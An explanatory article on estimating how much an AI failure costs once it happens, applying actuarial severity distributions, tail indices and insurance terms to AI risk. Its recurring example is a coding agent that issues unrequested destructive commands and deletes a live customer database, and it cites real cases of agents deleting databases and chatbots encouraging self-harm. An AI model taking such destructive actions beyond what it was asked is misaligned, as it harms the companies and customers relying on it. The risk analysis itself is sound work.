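# Estimating how much an AI failure would cost if it happened

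## What the cost distribution of a failure is

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or outage causes harm. The cost distribution of a failure gives the probability of each amount it could cost a named party, assuming the failure has already happened, so it does not measure how often failures happen. Actuaries call this a severity distribution and use it for fires, car crashes and data breaches.

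A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a mid-sized software company lets one change and delete the software and data its customers are using. Most of the agent's failures will cost little, such as a bug that an engineer notices within the hour and reverts. Occasionally, the agent will take the service down for a day. It could also delete a customer database and its backups, which would lead to refunds, lawsuits and perhaps the end of the company. A single failure rate counts all of these together, so it is of little use to anyone deciding how much money to set aside.

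### How often, and how bad

Expected loss joins the two questions:

expected loss per year = failures per year × average loss per failure

If the agent fails five times a year and the average failure costs $20,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. This product is exact as long as the size of each loss does not depend on the number of failures that year. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, prices insurance by starting with the same product, the expected number of claims times the expected amount per claim, and then adding margins for risk, expenses and profit.

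Insurers have a clerical reason to keep frequency and severity separate, since many store policy details in one file and claims in another. The better reason is that different measures reduce each one. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) makes this point for electricity grids, where prevention mainly lowers the number of losses and the ability to recover mainly lowers their size. For the coding agent, requiring a person to approve every deletion lowers the frequency of losses, while keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach lowers their severity.

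The frequency of claims and their average size can also change independently. In the textbook's opening chapter, Edward Frees analyzes claims from a Wisconsin fund that insures local public buildings. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of claims per policyholder hardly changed, from 1.22 to 1.24, but the average claim rose from $4,572 to $20,452 because of one claim of $12.9 million.

Engineers reached a similar split in a different way. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the nuclear power industry and its US regulator in particular have used this definition. To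 get the cost distribution of a failure from the triplets, an analyst keeps only the scenarios in which something fails and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical AI systems, A and B, each fail once every two years on average. Both have a median loss of $100,000 per failure, so half of their failures cost less than that and half cost more. They would look identical on a dashboard that shows only failure rates and median losses.

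Suppose both follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses tend to be lognormal when they are the product of several uncertain factors, such as the number of customers affected, the hours of outage and the cost per customer per hour. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) proposes the lognormal, alongside the thinner-tailed gamma distribution, for what a single request costs an AI provider, since long outputs and repeated tool calls also multiply the cost.

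The lognormal has two parameters. The first, μ, fixes the median, which is e^μ. The second, σ, fixes the spread: about two-thirds of losses fall within a factor of e^σ of the median, above or below. For system A, let σ = 2, so that factor is about 7. For system B, let σ = 3, and it is about 20. The average then follows from a short formula:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The average loss per failure is about $740,000 for system A and about $9 million for system B. If each system fails once every two years, the expected loss is about $370,000 a year for A and about $4.5 million a year for B.

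Hardly any of system B's failures cost close to the average. About one in fifteen costs more than $9 million, and these account for 93% of all the money lost. Even with the exact losses from ten failures of each system, a statistician could easily be unable to tell A from B.

Real losses vary about this widely. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* draws on US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, about 38,000 of which have recorded losses. Half of the paid claims exceeded $83,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. A lognormal curve through those two points has a σ of about 2.1. For software supply-chain claims, where malware or a crippling bug sits in a critical piece of software, the median was $252,666 and the top 2.5% exceeded $100 million, which gives a σ of about 3. The true σ for these claims is probably higher, because the extreme claims had reached the policy limit.

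The lognormal may even understate the largest losses here. The lognormal curve through Verizon's first two points has an average below $750,000, but Verizon says the actual average is in seven figures. It doesn't publish the exact number because it fears people would quote nothing else.

### The exceedance curve

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. Losing $10,000 every week and losing $52 million once a century have the same expected loss, but only the second would close a mid-sized company. They wanted a curve that gives, for every amount, the chance of a larger loss. They called it the risk curve, but it is more commonly called the exceedance curve.

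An analyst can build a cost distribution from a list of scenarios by adding up their probabilities, starting with the most expensive. Suppose that if the coding agent fails, there is a 60% chance of a quick repair costing $5,000, a 30% chance of a day's outage costing $100,000, a 9% chance of a deletion that backups can undo, costing $1 million, and a 1% chance of a permanent deletion costing $30 million. The chance of losing at least $30 million is then 1%, of losing at least $1 million 10%, and of losing at least $100,000 40%. The average cost is $423,000, of which $300,000 comes from the permanent deletion. An analyst who left that scenario out, or gave it a 0.1% chance, would get a much lower average from the same evidence about ordinary failures.

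For a continuous distribution the curve is a formula. With the lognormal it is

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

where X is the loss and Φ is the standard table of the bell curve. For the two invented systems this gives:

| Given one failure, chance of a loss above | System A (σ = 2) | System B (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $1 million | 12.5% | 22% |
| $10 million | 1.1% | 6.2% |
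| $100 million | 0.03% | 1.1% |

These are chances per failure. Insurers more often quote chances per year, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, give a toy record of four years with losses of 100 in the first, none in the second, 500 and 300 in the third, and 100 in the fourth. Half of the events were larger than 100, but only one year in four had an event larger than 100. If failures arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the link between the two is

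P(largest loss of the year > x) = 1 − e^(−λ·P(X > x))

For system A, at half a failure a year, the chance of a loss above $10 million in any given year is about 0.5%, or one year in 190. For system B it is about 3%, or one year in 33. Actuaries call these intervals return periods. The annual curve depends on how often failures happen, so a change in the failure rate shifts it even when the cost distribution of a failure stays the same.

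### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the average. System B qualifies. The Pareto distribution can go much further, and it is the usual model for the largest losses. Above some threshold u, its exceedance curve is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

The exponent α, called the tail index, determines how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. When α = 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, and when α = 2, it is a hundredth as likely. A lower index therefore means a heavier tail.

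In a Pareto tail, multiplying the loss by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, whereas in a lognormal that factor grows with the loss. In system A, which is lognormal, going from $1 million to $10 million divides the chance by about 12, and going from $10 million to $100 million divides it by almost 40. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the lognormal bends downwards, while a Pareto tail is a straight line with slope −α, as *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) describes for data on wealth. According to the same paper, a Pareto tail does not make the whole distribution Pareto. Losses below u can follow a different curve.

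If α is above 1, the average of the losses beyond the threshold is

mean = αu/(α − 1)

With u at $100,000, the average is $200,000 if the index α is 2, $300,000 if it is 1.5, $1.1 million if it is 1.1, and $10.1 million if it is 1.01. When α is close to 1, a small error in it therefore affects the estimate more than anything else does.

When α is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. If we divide losses into tenfold bands ($100,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, and so on), then at α = 1 each band is a tenth as likely as the one below it, but its losses are ten times as large. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the average, about $230,000, and because there is no highest band, the total grows without limit. At α = 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one before.

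At the start of *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) address the objection that no company can lose an infinite amount. They grant that the money in the world is finite and that any set of records has a finite average. But with an index this low, the average need not settle as more records come in. It can keep climbing, because sooner or later a loss arrives that outweighs all the earlier ones. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the losses, but the answer then depends on the cap, which doesn't come from the loss records. With α = 0.7 and u at $100,000, a cap of $10 million gives an average of about $1.1 million, and a cap of $1 billion gives about $5 million.

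Indices this low appear in measured data. Chen and Wang collect published estimates that include 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks (such as fraud and system breakdowns) and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents. Their list does not include AI failures. The cyber estimates imply an infinite average loss, which is hard to reconcile with a lognormal with σ = 2, whose average is finite. The two models can still give similar probabilities for ordinary losses and very different ones for the largest.

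### Who needs the severity half

Insurers need the cost distribution of a failure to set a price. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) base an AI premium on severity, probability and exposure (how much the customer uses the system), and adjust it for the system's design, the sector and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. They consider probability the harder factor to estimate, which is open to dispute. An insurer also needs to know the shape of the distribution, not only its average, to choose a policy limit (the most it will pay under a contract) and decide how much capital to hold. A more variable loss requires a larger reserve, even if the expected loss is the same. Trout and colleagues point out that if the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies stops helping, because potential catastrophic losses grow faster than premiums.

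Developers and regulators can use the cost distribution to make decisions about release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes that risk models produce estimates of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which is one point on an annual exceedance curve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a scheme in which developers would produce such estimates and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. Aviation can use a limit on frequency alone because its rule already specifies the severity of the failure. According to Murray and colleagues, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A frequency limit is not enough for a failure described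 only as "the coding agent failed", because that description doesn't specify the severity.

After an AI agent destroys a database, the owner's claim for damages depends on what the loss was worth. The agent's failure rate matters only in deciding whether someone was careless. Trout and colleagues estimate that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from the year before. Insurers will likely pay much of the damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites some estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of accidents and other civil wrongs.

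## Why cost is harder to estimate than failure rate

According to the bottleneck argument, uncertainty about the cost of a failure limits most estimates of AI risk much more than uncertainty about its frequency, so more accurate failure rates would improve those estimates only a little. The argument is mostly right for losses that have a heavy tail and no upper limit. It is wrong in some other cases, and Trout and colleagues take the opposite view.

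### Tests can measure a rate but not a cost

Before releasing a coding agent, a developer can give it 10,000 tasks on a copy of a company's systems. If the agent deletes something it shouldn't in 25 of them, its failure rate is about 0.25%, give or take a fifth of that. Running more tasks makes the estimate more precise.

Those 25 deletions cost nothing, because the copy has no customers. In a live system, the cost would depend on whether a backup existed, how soon an engineer noticed, what the customers were using the data for and what their contracts promised them. More test runs would not reveal any of these factors, which also differ between companies even when the agent makes the same mistake.

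The cost of a single type of AI failure can vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups four costs under one failure mode, an AI system confidently producing false content. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Two of these don't fit the category, because criminals made the deepfake on purpose and the settlement was about copyright. But even the two that clearly fit, Air Canada's and Google's, differ by a factor of more than 100,000, though Google's figure is a claim, not a payment.

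Insurers see a similar imbalance. The Geneva Association (2025), the industry's international think tank, judged generative AI against nine classic criteria for whether a risk is insurable. It found the worst problems in the maximum possible loss, the average loss and how little insurers know about their customers' systems. It considered loss frequency a lesser problem because it expects there to be enough failures to count in the medium term. This supports the bottleneck argument only modestly, because the association calls its ratings subjective, says current data are too thin to estimate either failure rates or costs precisely, and rated the average loss poorly partly because it is large.

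### What 25 large losses reveal

Suppose some companies pool their records and find 25 losses above $100,000. From these they can estimate the frequency of large losses and, if the tail is Pareto, its index α. Both estimates have a typical error of about 20%, but the error in α distorts the estimated cost far more.

If losses arrive independently, a count of k losses has a typical error of √k, or 1/√k as a fraction of the count. For 25 losses, that is 20%. If the 25 losses occurred over five years, the 95% range for the frequency is about three to seven a year. The expected loss is proportional to the frequency, so across that range it varies by about 40% in either direction.

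For α, the usual method is the Hill estimator, which dates from 1975:

1/α = average of ln(loss/u)

The analyst divides each large loss by the threshold u, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results and takes the reciprocal of that average to estimate α. With a threshold of $100,000 and losses of $150,000, $200,000 and $400,000, the logarithms average 0.83. The estimate of α is then about 1.2, which implies an average of about $580,000 for losses above the threshold. If the companies find a fourth loss, of $1.5 million, the count rises only from three to four, but α drops to 0.77 and the estimated average becomes infinite.

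For Pareto losses, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so an average of k of them also has a relative error of 1/√k. If the true α is 1.2, an analyst with 25 losses will estimate it at between about 0.73 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. The average loss is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so the true average is 6 times the threshold. An estimate of 1.67 would put it at only 2.5 times the threshold. An estimate of 1 or below, which occurs in about one sample in six, would make it infinite.

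Near the true value, a 1% error in α changes the average loss by about 1/(α − 1) percent, which is 5% when α is 1.2. A 1% error in the frequency changes the expected loss by 1%.

How many large losses would be enough? To stay within a factor of two of the truth, the average has to come out between 3 and 12 times the threshold, which requires an estimate of α between 1.09 and 1.5. The lower limit is only one eleventh below 1.2. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so

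1.96/√k = 1/11, which gives k ≈ 465

Sixteen losses are enough to estimate the frequency this well. If the coding agent causes one loss above $100,000 a year at each company that uses it, a single company would need 16 years of records to estimate the frequency and 465 years to estimate the average cost. 465 companies could instead pool one year of records, if their losses were similar and they were willing to share them. Waiting longer wouldn't work anyway, because agents change so quickly that past losses soon come from a different kind of system. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

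Even 465 is optimistic, because it assumes that the tail is exactly Pareto and that the range is as reliable in practice as in theory. In simulations for *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019), ranges of this kind were very poor at capturing the true value when there were few large losses. Some distributions also approach the Pareto shape only slowly. For a hard case of this kind, *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions* (2017) concludes that a good estimate from 30 or fewer observations is unrealistic, because the sample very probably contains too little information about the tail.

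Even with thousands of recorded losses, estimates of the average loss can differ widely. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analyzed cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie, of which 2,994 involved losses above about €10,000. They estimated that losses this large occurred 187 times a quarter, with a 95% range of 172 to 227. They estimated the tail index α at 1.24 with their own algorithm and about 1.02 with a standard maximum-likelihood fit. The first value implies that a large loss exceeds the threshold by about €42,000 on average, and the second implies about €480,000.

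With this many losses the 1/√k error is below 2%, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The two methods weight the extreme losses differently, which is one difficulty in fitting a distribution above a threshold. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer 1.24 because the other curve overstates the largest losses, and they conclude that the average is most probably finite. An analyst using only the standard method could not have ruled out an infinite average.

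### The losses missing from the sample

In a Pareto tail with exponent α, the costliest fraction p of losses accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total cost. When α is 1.2, the costliest 1% of large losses account for about 46% of the total. A sample of 50 large losses has a 60% chance (0.99^50) of including none of these. If it includes none, its average will most likely be far too low, and nothing in the records will show the error. The frequency estimate is barely affected, because one missing loss changes a count of 50 by 2%.

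Actuaries have a rule for how much experience is enough. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines a full credibility standard as the number of expected claims at which the actual number will be close enough to it, for example within 5% in 90% of cases. If claims arrive independently, this takes about 1,082 claims. To get the total cost within the same margin, an actuary has to multiply that number by

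1 + (standard deviation of a claim / average claim)²

For the two lognormal systems introduced earlier, this factor is e^(σ²). System A would need about 59,000 claims and system B almost 9 million. For a Pareto tail with α of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite, so the formula gives no finite answer.

*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) handles that case by measuring how quickly an average settles as data come in. It finds that a stable average takes over a billion more observations at an α of about 1.14, which Taleb associates with the 80/20 rule, than it would under a bell curve. The figure of 465 is much smaller because the Hill estimator uses the ordinary large losses to estimate how common the missing ones are. This works only if the tail keeps the same shape beyond the largest recorded loss.

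Large banks have already faced this problem. Under the Basel II rules, many had to estimate the operational loss they would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, reports that the severity distribution typically affects this estimate orders of magnitude more than the frequency of losses does.

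A simplified calculation shows why. If there are λ losses a year above u, the size that the year's largest loss has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding is about

u × (1000λ)^(1/α)

With five losses a year above $100,000 and α at 1.2, this extreme loss is $121 million. Raising the frequency by 20% increases it to $141 million, while lowering α by 20% increases it to $713 million. An extreme loss depends on the tail even more than the average loss does, so the difference between these two effects is larger for a bank's capital than for an insurance premium.

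Opdyke also gives an example in which he knew the right answer, a capital requirement of $391 million. His 1,000 simulated estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of $834 million. They were too high on average because underestimating α raises the result more than overestimating it lowers it. The same is true of the average loss, which is 6 times the threshold when α is 1.2. Underestimating α as 1.1 raises that to 11 times, while overestimating it as 1.3 lowers it only to 4.3 times. Opdyke proposes a correction that removes most of this bias and some of the scatter. Cope, Mignola and colleagues were less hopeful in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" given the data available to banks, and suggested changing the rules instead.

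### The case that probability is harder

Trout and colleagues think probability is harder to estimate than cost. They would estimate cost partly from similar incidents that did not involve AI. If a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, for example, the legal exposure is much the same as if an employee had done it, and they apply the same reasoning to data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. They would then use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, to find out how bad the worst failures could be. Probability is harder to estimate from other cases because two products built on the same model can fail in very different ways. Until insurers have enough records, Trout and colleagues would estimate it from simulations of ordinary use.

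This argument works well for the typical loss, because a company whose coding agent leaks 10,000 customer records can look up what such breaches usually cost. It is weaker for the average loss, because other fields also have trouble estimating their rare, very large losses. The cyber estimates that Chen and Wang collected imply an infinite average, while the tail index of 1.24 that Dacorogna and colleagues prefer implies a finite one. Both could be right, because the French complaints behind the 1.24 came from individuals and companies in rural and semi-urban areas, and other records cover different victims. But anyone who borrows a tail index for AI has to choose between them.

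Red teaming is better at finding the worst action an agent could take than at finding how much that action could cost. Testers can establish that an agent is able to delete a company's backups, but not what customers would sue for afterwards. Red teaming is most useful when it shows that the agent cannot reach the backups at all, because then nobody has to estimate the cost of the most expensive scenario.

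Borrowed costs may also go out of date. Trout and colleagues compare an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use, and find that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. The largest losses appear to be growing, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. They warn that the indices are noisy and cover few years. If these trends are real, estimates based on past failures will be too high for the current failure rate and too low for the worst current losses. It will be hard to check whether AI losses resemble non-AI losses because, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, public incident databases rarely if ever include exact costs.

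Another objection is that developers can't measure the failure rates that matter. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, points out that a model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business context. He has seen no public demonstration that a test result predicts how often losses occur and, through that, how large they are. Global Reinsurance reported that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also considers current evaluations unfit for setting insurance terms, because benchmarks score a model on fixed tasks under controlled conditions. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that observing a model in the lab can show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere.

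The failure rate of 0.25% in the 10,000 test tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of three or ten once engineers give the agent real work, and the expected loss would be wrong by the same factor. But the company can start correcting this error soon after release by counting failures, and after 16 of them it will know the rate to within a factor of two. Learning the costs takes longer because the expensive failures are rare and the lawsuits that follow can last for years.

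Counting failures doesn't help much in estimating the rate of an event that has never happened. If 1,000 companies each use the agent for a year and none of them permanently loses its database, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three per thousand companies per year. The true rate could be one in a thousand or one in ten million, a difference that would change the expected loss by a factor of 10,000. The cost of this failure is easier to estimate than its rate, at least for the company's shareholders, who normally can't lose more than their shares are worth.

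The cost of a catastrophe that affects a whole society can also be easier to estimate than its probability. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of over $10 trillion for the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States, which gives a rough idea of what an AI-assisted bioterrorist attack could cost. We have no comparable record for estimating the probability of such an attack. Analysts can ask experts about both, but experts tend to disagree more about quantities than about probabilities.

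### When cost is the harder half

For losses that do occur often enough to count, the answer depends on the tail index. If k large losses are the only evidence, the squared relative error of the expected loss is roughly

1/k + (1/k) × 1/(α − 1)²

The left-hand term comes from the frequency and the right-hand term from the tail index, α. The right-hand term is 25 times as large as the left when α is 1.2, four times as large when α is 1.5, equal to it when α is 2, and a quarter as large when α is 3. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only if α is below 2. All the estimates above for cyber losses and for banks' operational losses are below 2, but none of them is for AI failures. The formula is an approximation for small errors, and it understates the problem when α is close to 1.

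A limit on what one party can lose makes α matter less. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other model providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Insurers have policy limits, which reach $25 million to $50 million per customer for specialist AI coverage. The table shows how such a limit changes the protected party's average cost from a loss above $100,000. The three values of α are the true value from the example with 25 losses and the two ends of its 95% range.

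| Most the party can lose | α = 1.67 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $217,000 | $285,000 | $419,000 |
| $10 million | $242,000 | $401,000 | $1.0 million |
| $100 million | $248,000 | $474,000 | $2.1 million |
| No limit | $249,000 | $600,000 | infinite |

With a limit of $1 million, the highest and lowest average losses differ by less than a factor of two. The frequency estimated from the same 25 losses is at least as uncertain, ranging from three to seven a year. With a limit of $100 million, the average losses differ by a factor of almost nine, and cost is again harder to estimate than frequency.

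An insurer can also base a contract on something it can measure. Munich Re's aiSure, which Proeve describes as the first dedicated AI insurance, pays when a model's accuracy drops below an agreed threshold or its outputs become discriminatory. To price such a contract, the insurer still needs to know how much it will pay, but much of the difficulty is predicting how often the model will fall below the threshold.

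These limits shift damage to the customer without reducing it. If the coding agent destroys a customer database and its vendor owes only a year's fees, the software company bears the rest. The vendor can then concentrate on the failure rate, while the software company has to plan for rare, very large losses. The vendor can still lose a lot from a single failure, because the limit applies to each contract separately. If a faulty update makes the agent delete data at 10,000 companies on the same day, the vendor could owe 10,000 capped amounts. Its total loss then depends mainly on how many customers the fault reaches, which the contracts don't limit.

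## Choosing the event, the loss and the party that bears it

The vendor of a coding agent and the company that uses it can lose very different amounts from the same mistake, so an analyst has to decide whose loss to count before estimating it. The analyst also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, which costs to include, and what period and unit to use.

### One deletion, four losses

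Coding agents have already deleted live databases. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring agents, cites several cases from 2025 and 2026, including one in which the deletion took nine seconds.

Suppose the mid-sized software company has 550 business customers and asks its agent to clear out some old test records. The agent runs the command on the live database and deletes it. Engineers restore the previous night's backup after 18 hours, but that day's data is gone. The company then has these costs:

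| Cost to the company | Amount | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time, outside specialists, extra computing | $100,000 | first week |
| Refunds that its contracts promise after an outage | $150,000 | first month |
| Profit lost because customers cancel | $400,000 | first year |
| Compensation to customers who sue | $250,000 | third year |
| Lawyers' fees | $50,000 | third year |
| A regulator's fine | $50,000 | third year |

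An engineering manager would probably quote the repair bill of $100,000, and a finance director the company's total loss of $1 million.

What an insurer would pay is different again. Xu and colleagues calculate it as

payment = a(1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C)

where S is the loss, D the deductible, C the policy limit and ρ the share that the customer agrees to bear. The factor a, between 0 and 1, reduces the payment when the logs don't clearly show that the agent caused the loss. Suppose the company's policy covers repairs, compensation and lawyers, but not refunds, cancellations or fines. The covered loss is then $400,000. With a deductible of $100,000, a limit of $5 million, ρ at 10% and a at 0.8, the insurer pays $216,000.

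An insurer might also pay nothing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It notes that the same loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional mistake, and each description points to a different policy. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, while some insurers have started to exclude it outright. The study relies on insurers' public statements, so it can't show which claims they would pay. But its findings mean that a distribution fitted to insurance payments depends on the terms of the contracts as well as on the failures.

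If the outage and the missing data cost each customer $8,000 on average, the customers also lose $4.4 million between them. The company has already paid them $400,000 of that in refunds and compensation, so an analyst adding the two losses has to subtract this amount to avoid counting it twice. Together, the company and its customers lose $5 million.

| Definition of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
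| The company's repair bill | $100,000 |
| The insured claim | $216,000 |
| The company's total loss | $1 million |
| The loss to the company and its customers | $5 million |

The largest figure is 50 times the smallest, even though there is no uncertainty about what happened.

Society's loss differs from the last row because customers who cancel usually go to a competitor, which gains some of the profit that the company loses, and because the government receives the fine. If the competitor gained the full $400,000, society would lose about $4.55 million. It would lose more if the outage also hurt people who deal with those 550 businesses, such as patients whose clinic couldn't open its appointment book. The agent's vendor might owe only a year's fees.

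Damage to reputation is easy to count twice. Most of it is lost sales, which the table already includes as cancellations. A fall in the company's share price would mostly reflect the same lost sales, so adding it to the total would count them again.

The estimate also depends on the period it covers. The company has lost $250,000 after a month and $650,000 after a year, and an analyst who stops counting after a year misses more than a third of the final cost. A longer period includes the lawsuits, but it also makes the cause of the losses harder to establish. Some customers would have left anyway, so only cancellations above the usual rate belong in the loss. An analyst who wants the present value should also discount later payments. At 5% a year, the $350,000 due in the third year is worth about $302,000 if the company pays it exactly three years after the deletion.

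Some published figures are expected losses or premiums rather than the cost of a failure if it happens. Xu and colleagues work through a case in which an agent changes a live database without a trial run. They put the amount at stake at $29,200 and estimate a 22.1% chance of failure, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. Adding a margin for extreme losses and expenses brings the premium to $12,324. Only the $29,200 is an estimate of the cost if the failure happens.

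### What counts as a failure

Suppose that over a year the agent issues 200 destructive commands that nobody asked for. The company's permission settings block 180 of them, 19 each lead to a $5,000 repair, and one causes the deletion described above.

One analyst counts every such command as a failure and includes only repair costs. These add up to $195,000, so the average failure costs $975. Another analyst counts only outages that customers notice and includes the company's whole loss. The only such outage cost $1 million. The two averages differ by a factor of about 1,000, although the analysts agree on every fact. If both reported only "the average cost of an agent failure", a reader would think at least one of them was badly wrong.

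Mixing the two definitions is worse. Multiplying the first analyst's frequency by the second's severity gives 200 failures a year at $1 million each, or $200 million, when the company lost about $1.1 million. This mistake is easy to make with real data because developers' tests count wrong actions, while insurance records count losses big enough to claim for.

A narrow trigger, such as "a loss above $100,000", counts fewer failures than a wide one and gives a higher average loss. Either is fine if the frequency and severity estimates use the same trigger. The 180 blocked commands are near misses, and an analyst can record them separately instead of averaging them in as failures that cost nothing.

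Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template that makes some of these choices explicit. It specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For the coding agent, the question could be how many deletions of customer data that take more than an hour to restore occur per year among software companies that give an agent write access to their live systems. Mengesha and colleagues designed the template for counting harms, so a cost estimate needs a second question, such as how much each of these deletions costs the company over three years, in 2026 dollars.

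### One event or many

Suppose the agent repeats its mistake and deletes three databases in one night, each with a covered loss of $2 million. The policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $3 million, both per event. For simplicity, the insurer pays all of the loss above the deductible, up to the limit. It pays $3 million if the deletions count as one event and $5.7 million if they count as three.

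After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one occurrence or two. The policy limit was about $3.5 billion per occurrence.

Grouping losses doesn't change their total, but it makes failures look rarer and the tail look heavier. For example, three losses of $2 million become one loss of $6 million. The right choice depends on who will use the estimate. An insurer that needs enough money to survive many losses at once should group them by their common cause, but a customer whose data was in only one of the databases has no reason to.

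Public records don't settle what counts as one event, because one entry can stand for one victim or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 12 matching entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Some entries described a single person and others a whole service. If the resulting lawsuits cost $100 million (an invented figure), the average cost would be $8.3 million per entry but could be as low as about $900 per conversation.

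### Putting a price on deaths and injuries

Some failures kill or injure people, and an analyst who wants a single total has to express these harms in money. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together would be expected to save one life. The US Department of Transportation sets it at $13.7 million in 2024 prices.

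Most of the evidence comes from wages. If 10,000 workers each require an extra $1,370 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $13.7 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average. The department values a "serious" injury at 10.5% of this amount, or about $1.4 million, and a "critical" one at 59.3%, or about $8.1 million.

People object to this figure for several reasons. Those who accept a small risk for $1,370 would not accept certain death for $13.7 million, so the figure is little help in valuing very large risks or the deaths of people whose names we know. It also rises with income, so an analyst who used local values would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss than one in a rich country, which many people find unacceptable. And workers receive extra pay for the risk they accept, whereas a bystander whom an AI system injures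 has usually not agreed to any risk.

Defenders of putting a dollar value on life reply that refusing to do so doesn't avoid the trade-off. A company that rejects a $5 million safeguard expected to save one life has valued that life at less than $5 million, whether or not it wrote the number down. This is a good argument for using a value when choosing between safeguards, but a weaker one for publishing only the total, because a reader can't tell whether a loss of $137 million means ten deaths or a large outage. If a report lists deaths, injuries and financial losses separately, then gives the total and the value used, readers can substitute their own value.

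The value of a statistical life belongs in an estimate of society's loss but not in an estimate of a company's own loss, because a company isn't charged that amount when someone dies. What it pays depends on the court, the settlement and its insurance.

### What laws and companies call catastrophic

Legislators and AI companies mostly avoid converting harm to people into money by setting a separate threshold for each. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with laws like this one, uses similar numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*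 (2025), its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, sets far higher thresholds. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires some providers to report incidents in which a single person dies.

| Text and term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | one death, or serious harm to one person's health | serious harm to property, no amount given |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage |
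| Frontier Governance Framework, "systemic risk" | more than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage |
| Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

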